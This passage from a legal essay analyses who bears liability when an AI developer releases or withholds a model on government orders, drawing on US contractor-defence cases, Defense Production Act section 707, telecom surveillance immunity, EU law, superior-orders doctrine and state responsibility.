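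The answers depend on how closely the order matches the complaint. In every case in the table, the agency had the power to give the order and the firm had told the agency about the flaw.

| What the agency ordered | What the victims complain about | The firm's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Release this version now, without waiting for the repair | The firm released a model with a known flaw | Strong |
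| Release the model to these customers by Friday | The firm left the flawed feature switched on | Weak, if the firm could have switched it off by Friday |
| Release this version now, without waiting for the repair | The firm did not warn customers or monitor for attacks | Weak, unless the order ruled this out |

A firm ordered to release a particular version unrepaired cannot obey and also repair it, so the order is like the specification for the helicopter's hatch. If the order sets only a date and a list of customers, the firm can still take precautions without disobeying, as with the contract for the air conditioner.

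Courts would also have to decide how well the contractor cases fit AI. *Boyle* concerned equipment built to the government's specifications, but a commercial model that an agency buys unchanged looks more like a stock product. A developer that receives an order from a regulator may have no government contract. It could instead rely on a more general principle, which the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely*. If a company cannot comply with both a federal directive and state law, state law must yield, provided that the federal requirement comes from the Constitution or a valid statute.

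The same comparison applies to an order to withhold a model. If an American customer sued over losing access to Fable 5, Anthropic would have to show that it had no other way to comply with the order of 12 June in time.

### Testing an "any lawful use" clause and a request

A contract term that allows the government "any lawful use" of a model gives the developer a much weaker defence than an order does, because it specifies little about how the developer should build the model. Suppose a department uses a model under such a term to select targets, and the model mistakes a bus for a military vehicle. The developer could argue that the military itself decided to fire, and under *Hencely* a claim attacking that decision might fail. But the victims' families could instead claim that the developer trained or tested the model carelessly, and the term would not show that the government had chosen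 the training or testing methods.

Amodei's emails to the Pentagon about autonomous warfare would help Anthropic meet *Boyle*'s warning condition, but the company would still need to show that the government had approved precise specifications. A developer would have a better defence if the department had tested the model, approved a written limit on its error rate for recognising vehicles, and received a model that met the limit.

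The word "lawful" also limits the clause, so officials who used the model for illegal surveillance would be acting outside it. The developer could not then use *Yearsley* to defend helping them, because the government cannot pass on a legal right that it does not have. A developer that had no way of knowing about the surveillance might still avoid liability by showing that it had not been careless.

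A government request gives the developer the weakest defence, because the developer is free to refuse it and can still take the care that state law requires. GEO could not persuade the district court that any term of its government contract required the work policies, and a firm whose only evidence is a telephone call is in a worse position.

If the official also hints that the firm could lose its licence, the firm may deserve less blame for giving in. But the defences in *Yearsley* and *Boyle* depend on what the government validly authorised or specified, and a threat is not a valid authorisation or specification. A firm that gives in to a threat may therefore have a weaker defence than one that waits for a formal order. The threatened firm would do better to ask the official for an order that names the legal power behind it, and to describe the flaw in the same letter.

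## Statutes that protect a firm for obeying

Some statutes protect firms that obey a formal order, which gives a firm another reason to ask for one. The defences that judges created in *Yearsley* and *Boyle* depend on what the government validly authorised or specified. A legislature can protect a firm on easier terms, even if the order turns out to be unlawful.

### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

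In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Under section 707 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4557), nobody has to pay damages or a penalty for anything they did, or failed to do, that resulted "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, rule or regulation made under the Act. This holds even if a court later declares the order invalid. Captain Little had to pay damages in 1804 because his orders exceeded the government's power, and section 707 was written to spare a company that result.

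The words "directly or indirectly" could cover a great deal. Suppose the government uses the Act to put its own work first, and a hospital sues an AI developer over slower service. The hospital's loss results directly from the developer's compliance. Suppose instead that the agency uses the Act to order the release of the flawed model, and an attacker causes the $100 million loss. That loss arguably results from compliance too, though less directly.

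In *Brief for the United States*, Days, Hunger and colleagues (1995) argued for the government in the Supreme Court that section 707 covers only the first kind of case, protecting a contractor only from customers whose orders were displaced or delayed by the government's priority. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit had taken the same view. The statute's wording doesn't mention customers, which favours the broader reading, but the Supreme Court has left the question open. A developer therefore cannot be confident that section 707 would protect it from the attacker's victims.

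Even on the broad reading, section 707 requires that the harm result from compliance, so it should not excuse a failure to warn customers if the order left the firm free to warn them. The section also covers only orders made under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June was based on export controls, so Anthropic could not use section 707 as a defense against a customer who sued over losing access to Fable 5.

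### Why a protected firm may still pay

The Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) concerned two manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam to destroy the enemy's hiding places and food. One, the Thompson company, at first declined to bid, according to the appeals court's opinion on Justia. The government then used the Defense Production Act to make it produce the herbicide under threat of civil and criminal fines. The military also prescribed the formula and told the manufacturers to mark the drums with an orange band and nothing else that identified the contents.

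In the late 1970s veterans began to sue the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic by-product. The trial judge rejected the manufacturers' section 707 defence, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two companies spent over $9 million more on lawyers. They then asked the government to reimburse them.

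The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". An immunity defeats a claim against the firm, whereas an indemnity is a promise to reimburse the firm for what it has to pay. Thompson argued that the government had implicitly promised an indemnity by forcing it to make the product. Rehnquist answered that federal law generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress had also passed statutes allowing indemnities in certain fields, such as nuclear accidents, which would be unnecessary if compulsion alone implied a promise to pay.

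The companies had settled claims that they might have defeated. Nearly 300 veterans who stayed out of the settlement sued separately and lost, and an appeal court upheld the result because of the government contractor defence. The Federal Circuit concluded that Hercules and Thompson had taken on the cost voluntarily by settling. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought this conclusion relied on hindsight. In 1984 the law was so unclear that the two trial judges who considered the contractor defence had reached opposite conclusions about it.

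Both sides also made arguments about fairness. Breyer stressed the companies' allegation that the government knew about the danger and hid it, which kept them from charging a price that covered the risk. But Days and colleagues said the larger manufacturers knew a good deal about dioxin. Hercules had changed its production method to eliminate dioxin after a meeting called by another manufacturer, and nobody told the government about the meeting. Rehnquist added that the companies' appeal to fairness was weaker because the veterans could not recover from the government either.

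An AI developer that expects lawsuits should therefore ask, before it complies, whether the agency can offer a written indemnity and under which statute. If the developer in the release case settled with the victims for $60 million, it could not recover any of that money under section 707.

### Threats, voluntary agreements and the Act's expiry date

A threat to use the Act is not an order made under it, so section 707 may not protect a firm that gives in before an order arrives. But in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that informal government demands could excuse a manufacturer's delay. An airline had sued over the late delivery of its jets. The manufacturer had put military work for the Vietnam War first, often at officials' request rather than under a formal order. However, the contract itself excused delays due to government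 priorities, and the airline was a displaced customer, the kind of claimant that even the narrow reading of section 707 covers. The ruling would be much less useful to a developer that released a flawed model after a threat and was then sued by strangers.

The Commerce Department's rule, *Protection against claims* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is slightly broader than the statute because it also protects compliance with "an official action". A firm could argue that this covers a written instruction from the department even if nobody called it an order, but it probably does not cover a remark at the end of a meeting.

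The Act treats *voluntary agreements* differently. Under section 708, the government can bring competitors together to plan for national defence. The president used this power for munitions in June 2026, and Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that the power lets companies cooperate in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive. Section 708 gives participants a defence to competition claims and, in some emergencies, to breach-of-contract claims, but no general defence to claims by people their products injure.

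Most of the Act's powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. They were due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) text moved the date. The president signed the bill in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programmes it extended. Sections 707 and 708 have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If the other powers lapsed, a firm that had obeyed an earlier order could still rely on section 707, but the government could not use the lapsed powers to issue new orders.

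### The telephone companies and warrantless surveillance

Section 707 existed before anyone obeyed the orders it covers. Congress protected the telephone companies after they had already obeyed.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications of people in the United States without a court's permission, and telephone companies helped. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits claiming that the companies had broken privacy laws. In the best-known case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, a retired AT&T technician described equipment in San Francisco that he said copied internet traffic for the NSA. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case in 2006. He thought no reasonable company could have believed the alleged surveillance was legal.

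Federal law had for decades protected telephone companies that had a court order, or a written certification from the Attorney General or certain other officials that the law required no warrant. This gave companies a good reason to ask for one of these documents, and at least one company seems to have done so. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of Qwest, said through his lawyer that Qwest had turned down a request for customers' call records after learning that the government had no warrant or other legal authority for it.

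According to a 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the companies that helped had received letters saying that the president had authorised the programme. All but one of the letters added that the Attorney General had determined it to be lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, said the president's counsel had made that determination.

In July 2008 Congress passed an immunity that fitted these letters. Under section 1885a of title 50, a court must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that one of five conditions holds. Three of them involve forms of legal authority such as a court order. The other two are:

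- The company helped with a programme that the president had authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. It must have had a written request or directive from the Attorney General or the head of an intelligence agency, or one of their deputies, stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful.
- The company did not provide the help that the customers alleged.

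The judge checks only whether substantial evidence supports the certification, so a letter that described the programme as lawful need not have been correct. The judge can examine the evidence in secret, and if the Attorney General says disclosure would harm national security, the public ruling must not reveal which condition applied. A dismissal could therefore mean either that a company helped with illegal surveillance after receiving such a letter or that it gave no help.

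Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the lawsuits in June 2009. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011. It rejected the customers' arguments that Congress had given the Attorney General too much power and had denied them due process. It also noted that the statute still allowed them to sue the government. Their main lawsuit against the NSA lasted until 2022 and ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

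The immunity removed the companies' liability without settling whether they were to blame, because no court decided whether they should have believed the letters. When a case has been dismissed under such a statute, an inquiry still has to establish what the company knew, what the letter said and whether anyone at the company questioned it.

### Legal requirements in European product liability

The European Union protects firms through a defence that applies to every manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

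Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, has a similar defence for compliance with "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities". The new wording is less specific about where the requirement comes from, but it must still be a legal requirement. An official's request does not qualify, because the firm may lawfully refuse it. A contract term binds the firm only because the firm agreed to it, so a court would probably not accept the term as a defence against an injured person who did not.

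A binding order may not be enough either. The defect has to result from complying with the order, and an order to release the model by Friday would not require a faulty safeguard. The defence would suit a developer whose product was attacked through a weakness the law required, such as a way for police to read encrypted messages. A developer that relied on an American order would face a further difficulty, because Article 11 does not specify whether a foreign state's requirements count.

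The directive would also cover only part of the loss in the release case. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for purely financial losses or for property and data they use only for work. Companies that the attacker harmed would have to sue under other laws.

### State compulsion in competition law

European competition law has a stricter and better developed rule about government instructions. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the ban on anti-competitive conduct applies only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies do not break the ban if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, but they do break it if the law leaves them some room to compete and they choose not to.

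The Court explained the consequences in a 2003 case about a consortium of Italian match manufacturers that operated under national law. Authorities cannot punish companies for past conduct that national law required, even if the law itself violated European rules. Once the competition authority has definitively ruled that the national law must be set aside, companies cannot use it to defend their later conduct. If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the companies are liable, but the authority may reduce their fines.

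Official approval does not count as compulsion. Deutsche Telekom argued that the German regulator had approved its charges, but in 2010 the Court upheld a fine because the company could have avoided squeezing its rivals' margins by adjusting its retail prices.

This could easily matter to AI developers. Suppose an official asks several developers to delay their next models by a month, and they agree on the date among themselves. In Europe, the request would at most reduce their fines. If a valid law required each of them to wait, they would have a defence for the delay, but not for also agreeing on prices.

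### Whether such shields are a good idea

The best argument for shielding firms is that governments sometimes need help quickly. A telephone company cannot easily check whether a secret programme is legal, and an AI developer ordered to hand over a model during an attack may have only hours to decide. If firms expect to be sued for obeying, they will consult lawyers before they act. The Senate Intelligence Committee made a similar argument in 2007, warning that without an immunity companies might be reluctant to cooperate in future. This argument is stronger for an immunity that firms know about in advance than for one passed in 2008 to cover decisions made in 2001. But a retroactive immunity can also encourage future cooperation, because companies will remember whether Congress protected them last time.

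When a statute protects a firm, the victims bear the cost. If section 707 protected the developer in the release case and the government were immune too, the victims would recover nothing from either. Protection can also make firms less careful. Suppose the developer could spend $2 million on extra monitoring before the release, cutting the chance of a $100 million attack from 20 percent to 5 percent and saving other people an expected $15 million. A firm that would have to pay for the loss should buy the monitoring, but a fully protected firm would lose $2 million by doing so. It might still buy the monitoring to protect its reputation, or because a court might not count the lack of monitoring as part of compliance and so leave the firm liable for it.

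Shields also weaken a check on the government. If Nacchio's account is accurate, Qwest refused a request that officials could not justify. A company that knows a reassuring letter will protect it has less reason to ask whether the letter is true.

Some of these drawbacks can be avoided. Congress could limit the shield to firms that give the agency their safety team's findings before obeying, and could compensate victims from public funds. Firms would then have a reason to disclose the flaw, and the agency would have to consider the cost of compensation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies that share information about vulnerabilities with the government and each other. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups consider the law essential to a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and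 fixing flaws with AI. The protection has lapsed twice since autumn 2025, and the current extension ends in December.

Congress is also considering a bill to change the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill would extend the Act to 2031 and let the president require firms to put government work first only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The main changes the report lists do not include new legal protection for AI developers. Because the bill would narrow the president's power to give orders, officials could end up relying more on requests, which section 707 may not cover.

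## When officials and the state answer for the instruction

If a statute or the contractor defence protects the firm, victims can pursue only the attacker and the government that gave the instruction. They may want a court to convict an official, or the state to admit fault or pay. Different courts handle these claims under different rules, so an official or state that can be held responsible in one court may be immune in another.

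### Orders as a defence in criminal law

In 1906 the international lawyer Lassa Oppenheim wrote that an enemy could not punish soldiers who broke the laws of war on orders, because only their commanders were responsible. Charles Garraway, who was in the British delegation that negotiated the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), describes in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) how lawyers abandoned this claim of complete transfer. After the First World War, a German court tried members of a submarine crew for machine-gunning the survivors of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court accepted that subordinates can normally assume their orders are lawful, but held that these men had to be punished because everyone knows it is unlawful to kill defenceless people in lifeboats.

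The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leaders, let the judges reduce a defendant's sentence because he had followed orders, but not acquit him on that ground. The judges added that the true test was whether he had been able to make a moral choice. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated this in its *Principles of International Law recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950). Under Principle IV, an order from a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The General Assembly had asked the Commission only to formulate the tribunal's principles, so the Commission did not decide whether they were already law.

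The ICC's treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, is more precise. Under Article 33, an order is a defence only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not *manifestly unlawful*.

An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality is obvious to anyone who receives it. The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann compared this to a black flag flying above the order. An order to shoot people in lifeboats is manifestly unlawful, but an order to shell a house that headquarters wrongly describes as an arms depot is not. Article 33 of the Rome Statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, which in practice limits the defence of superior orders to war crimes.

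The ICC tries people, not companies, and few AI executives could use Article 33. The defence first requires a legal obligation to obey, which a government request doesn't create. In *Al Hassan*, its first ruling on the article, the court also restricted the defence to people who commit a crime, excluding those who only help. A developer that supplies a model for selecting targets would usually be a helper. Fin-Jasper Langmack criticises this restriction in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, because nothing in the drafting history suggests that states intended it. He also points out that a soldier who organises supplies from a distant command centre may find it harder to judge an order than the soldier who carries out the attack. The same is true of an engineer who never learns how the military uses the model.

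In *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, Vallini (2026) distinguishes orders that guide people from orders that coerce them, and denies that an order can justify an international crime. At most, an order can help to excuse someone who was mistaken about the facts or the law, or who acted under duress. This is stricter than Estlund's view that a jailer does nothing wrong by carrying out a mistaken sentence.

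### German industrialists and state production quotas

US military tribunals at Nuremberg later tried executives of Flick, Krupp and IG Farben, three German companies that had used forced labour. Many pleaded *necessity*, saying that the government had set production quotas they could meet only with the workers it supplied, and that it would have punished them severely for refusing. Their crimes were incomparably worse than releasing a flawed model, but the judges had to decide how much a company can blame on a government's demands.

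The plea succeeded for four of the six defendants from Flick, a coal and steel group. The state had allocated the workers and supervised the programme in detail, and its secret police were ready to punish anyone who obstructed it. The four had submitted to the programme, some with misgivings.

The defence of necessity failed for Friedrich Flick and for an executive named Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of railway freight cars than the government required, and had helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build the cars. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal said these steps began "not in governmental circles but in the plant management".

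*The Krupp Trial* (1948) reports that the judges convicted eleven of the twelve Krupp defendants over forced labour and sentenced Alfried Krupp, the firm's owner, to twelve years in prison. They held that compulsion excuses a person only if it makes him do what he would not otherwise have done. They found that the firm had shown an "ardent desire to employ forced labour", so its managers wanted the same thing as the government. As in Frankfurt's example of Jones, a threat does not excuse someone who was going to act anyway. The judges also considered what each defendant honestly believed, so a director could not use a danger he had never feared as a defence.

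The tribunals disagreed about the danger of refusing. The IG Farben judges thought the government would have treated an executive's defiance as sabotage, and they heard credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of one. The Krupp judges thought that refusing would probably have cost Krupp his plant and the other defendants their jobs, at worst. A defence document showed that the High Command had dismissed a general for refusing to deport French workers to Germany, though an industrialist might have been punished more harshly. Under either view, a defendant who had wanted the workers could not use the danger as a defence.

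IG Farben, a chemical company, built a synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz, partly because the concentration camp could supply labour. The government wanted another rubber plant, but the evidence did not show that it had forced the company to build one there. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal convicted the three officials most directly responsible for the construction, along with other defendants. It also stated the general rule that a government decree supports a plea of necessity only if it deprives the defendant of a moral choice. The plea fails if the defendant was responsible for the decree, went beyond what it required, or acted on his own initiative.

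Suppose the agency orders the AI developer to give the flawed model to ten hospitals, and the developer's sales team persuades officials to add forty commercial customers. If the attacker gets in through one of those forty, the firm cannot truthfully say the government forced that release on it. An inquiry would also need to find out who asked for the extra customers. The Krupp judges held that a board seat alone was not enough to convict someone; the person must have personally done the act, or directed or permitted it.

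### The person who gives the order

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who orders a crime is criminally responsible if someone commits or attempts it. US federal law likewise treats a person who commands a crime as though he had committed it. The same rule applies to a person who wilfully causes someone else to do the criminal act, so an official cannot escape liability by using a subordinate who does not know the facts.

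Some countries have special rules for superiors in public office. CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order* reproduces one under which a superior who incites a subordinate's unlawful official act faces the same penalty as the act carries. The rule also applies to a superior who tries and fails to incite the act, or who lets it happen. But it concerns officials who instruct other officials, and an AI company's managers are not usually officials.

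These rules cover few of the instructions an AI developer is likely to receive, because they require a crime and, usually, that the official intended it. An official who orders a release because he wrongly thinks monitoring will contain the flaw has made a bad decision, but probably not a criminal one. Even an official who hid that criminals were probing for the flaw may not have wanted them to succeed. An official who tells a developer to help with surveillance he knows is a crime is at much greater risk of liability.

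### When a company's act counts as an act of the state

A state can be responsible under international law even if none of its officials has committed a crime. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the rules in articles that are not a treaty but that international courts often follow. A state is responsible for an act that breaches one of its international obligations and is *attributable* to it, meaning that the act counts as the state's own.

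A company's act can be attributed to the state in two main ways. Article 5 applies if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority. GEO's detention of people for ICE would probably qualify. Article 8 applies if the company in fact acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the agency ordered the developer to release the model to a list of customers, the release would probably be an act of the state under Article 8, but the attack would not.

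Control is harder to prove than an instruction. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did. For the contras' violations to count as acts of the United States, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which they occurred.

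The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later held in the *Tadic* case that "overall control" of an armed group was enough. The Commission's commentary notes that the tribunal was deciding an individual's guilt and the rules that applied to the conflict, not a state's responsibility. The International Court of Justice kept the stricter test in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's case against Serbia, which included the murder of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that the court did not hold Serbia directly responsible for the genocide but found that it had failed in its duty to prevent it. The court ordered no compensation for this failure because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have stopped the killing.

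Depending on Pentagon contracts does not make a developer part of the state, because money and dependence do not amount to effective control. But soldiers and officials who use its model are part of the state, and whatever they do in that capacity is attributable to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if they exceed their authority. Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic was therefore an act of the United States under international law, although American law gave him no such power and Hobbes would have called it Hegseth's own act.

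Attributing an act to the state makes the state responsible without clearing the person who did it, so responsibility is shared rather than transferred. Article 58 leaves open whether anyone acting on a state's behalf is individually responsible, and the International Law Commission explains that its articles do not cover the responsibility of non-state entities. An international court could therefore treat the release as an act of the state while an American court treats it as the firm's own negligence.

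The attacker's victims could rarely use these rules themselves. A foreign hospital would normally have to persuade its own government to bring the claim. It would also have to identify an international obligation that the release had breached. An American hospital would have no foreign government to act for it.

### When national law conflicts with human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe what companies should do when a state's demands threaten people's rights. They are not legally binding. Under the Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and complying with national law is not always enough to fulfill it.

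Under Principle 23, a company should obey the law wherever it operates, but should look for ways to honour human rights when the law conflicts with them. If it cannot respect them fully, it should respect them as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show what it tried. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, even where local law would not punish it.

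Anthropic did not face such a conflict in February 2026, because it could refuse the Pentagon's terms without breaking any law. An order under the Defense Production Act could have created one. The principles do not clearly require a company to disobey a binding order, but under them the company should challenge the order where it can, comply as narrowly as possible and keep evidence of both.

### Suing the United States and its officials

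People can claim money from the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims over wrongful acts by federal employees if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances. But its *discretionary-function exception* bars claims over an official's use of discretion, even if the official abused it.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained how to apply the discretionary function exception. A baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family claimed that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the regulations required. The Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. When officials do have a choice, the exception applies only if it is the kind of choice that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost.

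In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), by contrast, the Court ruled for the government. A fire on a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board, and the airline and victims' families blamed federal regulators for approving the aircraft without checking it properly. The regulators had relied on spot checks, and the Court held that choosing how thoroughly to check manufacturers' work was a policy decision. It regarded the manufacturer as responsible for meeting the safety rules and the agency as responsible for policing compliance.

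The release case is closer to the aircraft than to the vaccine, unless some regulation specified what the agency had to test. The agency weighed the hospitals' need for the model against the danger of the flaw, so the victims would probably lose even if it did so carelessly. Other exceptions would defeat other claims:

- The Act excludes claims for misrepresentation, which could protect the government if an official hid the danger.
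- It excludes claims for interference with contracts, which could stop a customer from suing over lost access to Fable 5.
- It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which would leave out a hospital abroad.

Suing the official personally would not help the victims much. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the Attorney General can certify that the official was acting within the scope of their job, and the United States then replaces the official as the defendant. The victims can dispute the certification, but if it stands, the government can invoke all its exceptions. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the parents of a baby injured at birth in a US Army hospital in Italy sued the doctor. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue the doctor, even though the exception for foreign claims also kept them from recovering from the government.

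The Westfall Act does not apply to claims that an official violated the Constitution. But no statute gives people a general right to damages from federal officials for such violations, and since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court has left judges very little room to allow new kinds of claim. Presidents have even more protection. Under *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts. Under *Trump v. United States* (2024), a former president is also immune from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, and at least presumptively immune for his other official acts.

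Courts can still order officials to stop. The California court's injunction, for example, blocks one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. An injunction helps a firm that challenges an instruction early, but it does not compensate people the instruction has already harmed.

### How France compensates people

In France, administrative courts can order the state to pay for the faults of its public services, and a victim need not identify the official responsible. Some fields have a stricter test. People who lost money in a failed bank, for example, must prove serious fault by the banking supervisor.

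The French state may also have to pay when it has done nothing wrong, if a lawful decision places an unusually heavy burden on a few people for everyone else's benefit. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, applied this principle to La Fleurette, a dairy company. Parliament had banned imitation cream to protect the milk industry, so La Fleurette had to stop making one of its products. The court ordered the state to compensate the company.

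A developer that had to withhold a harmless model to serve a wider policy could make an argument similar to La Fleurette's. Its case would be much weaker if the model was dangerous, since nobody had claimed that La Fleurette's product threatened public health. In the release case, the attacker's victims would need to prove that the agency was at fault, perhaps seriously at fault. They might fail, but the court would examine whether the agency had decided carelessly. An American court that applied the discretionary-function exception would dismiss the case without deciding whether the agency had been careless.

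### When nobody pays

The contractor defence in *Boyle* exists partly to protect the government's discretionary choices, so the facts that help the firm often also help the government. Suppose the firm warns the agency about the flaw, and the agency considers the warning but orders the firm to release that version anyway. The firm then has a strong defence, and the agency has made the kind of policy decision it can't be sued for. If the attacker has no money, the victims bear the whole $100 million loss.

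| What happened before the release | The firm | The United States | Who might pay the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency considered the flaw and validly ordered this version's release | Strong defence | Probably immune | Nobody |
| The agency did the same but skipped a test that a regulation required | Probably a strong defence | Possibly liable | The United States |
| An official asked for the release by telephone | No defence | Probably immune | The firm |
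| The firm hid the flaw to obtain an order | No defence | Probably immune | The firm |

In the last two versions, the firm may also have to pay for the government's share of the fault. The firm and the agency behave best in the first version, but the victims recover the least. The veterans who stayed out of the Agent Orange settlement were in a similar position and recovered nothing from either the manufacturers or the government.

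The case for protecting agencies is that a judge is poorly placed to decide how many hospitals an agency should protect and at what risk. The case for protecting suppliers is that they should not have to pay for a choice the government made. But neither reason explains why the victims should bear the losses from a decision that benefited other people. In international law, a state that shows its act was not wrongful, for instance because of an emergency, may still have to compensate those who suffered material loss, under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

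Congress closed a similar gap in 1976, when the government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu but manufacturers feared lawsuits. Congress let injured people sue the United States instead of the manufacturers, and let the government recover its costs from any manufacturer that had been negligent. A similar law for government-directed releases of AI models would compensate victims without making a firm liable for the government's choice. It would also give the agency a financial reason to take the safety team's warning seriously.

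### What approving Fable 5 commits the government to

Two statements by senior officials in 2026 seem to differ on who is responsible for an AI model. In June, as Gold reported, Howard Lutnick said that the Commerce Department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the president's Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026).

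The statements are compatible. Clayton was rejecting the idea that a developer can blame an autonomous system for what it does. He had also discussed Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He was not talking about a model that officials had examined and approved. Anthropic can be responsible for what Fable 5 does, and the Commerce Department for how well it analysed the model.

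Clayton also called the government "the cop on the beat", which resembles the Supreme Court's view of the aircraft regulators in *Varig*. A police officer who fails to stop a burglary has not committed it. But the Commerce Department was more involved than an officer on patrol. It had restricted this particular model because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards, and then spent two weeks on it before lifting the controls. If an attacker later used the same weakness, the department could not claim ignorance.

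Approval therefore makes the department answerable for its own analysis. It should be able to explain what it tested, what risk it accepted and whether it set any conditions. But Lutnick's remark would not make everything Fable 5 does an act of the United States. Under Article 11 of the Commission's articles, someone else's conduct counts as a state's act only if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. According to the Commission's commentary, verbal approval is generally not enough. Iran met this test in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it.

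The government is also unlikely to have to pay for harms that follow its approval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no published thresholds show when a company has failed to meet its commitments, and that nobody knows which agency is supposed to check. Its main concern is that officials will punish companies unfairly, but the same vagueness makes it harder for victims to win damages from the government. Officials can't break a mandatory rule if none exists, so the exception that failed to protect the government in the vaccine case would probably succeed here.

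Anthropic won an injunction against one of the government's designations, so Cato overstates its case in suggesting that companies cannot challenge the government in court. Cato is closer to right about export controls, which Congress has exempted from the usual procedures for judicial review of agency decisions. Emil Michael, the vice chair of Clayton's task force, has said that the government will probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

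The task force has until early February 2027 to make recommendations, and is considering requiring developers to report incidents. It could also recommend rules for the agencies, such as a list of tests that officials must complete before approving a model. An agency that skipped one of those tests could no longer claim that it had used its discretion.

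## How people assign blame when someone acted on instructions

Lutnick and Clayton were speaking in public, and the public forms its own view of who is to blame, whatever the courts decide. An instruction can change how responsible the person who follows it feels and whom onlookers blame for the result. Evidence about one effect does not establish the other. For example, an engineer may feel that the agency is responsible for releasing the model, while customers blame her employer.

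### Why people obey harmful orders

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping study how punishment affects learning. A scientist instructed each volunteer to give electric shocks of increasing voltage to a person behind a wall, who was an actor and felt nothing. According to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Milgram ran 24 versions of the experiment. In some, about two thirds of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, but others had no such majority.

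Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of the person giving the orders.

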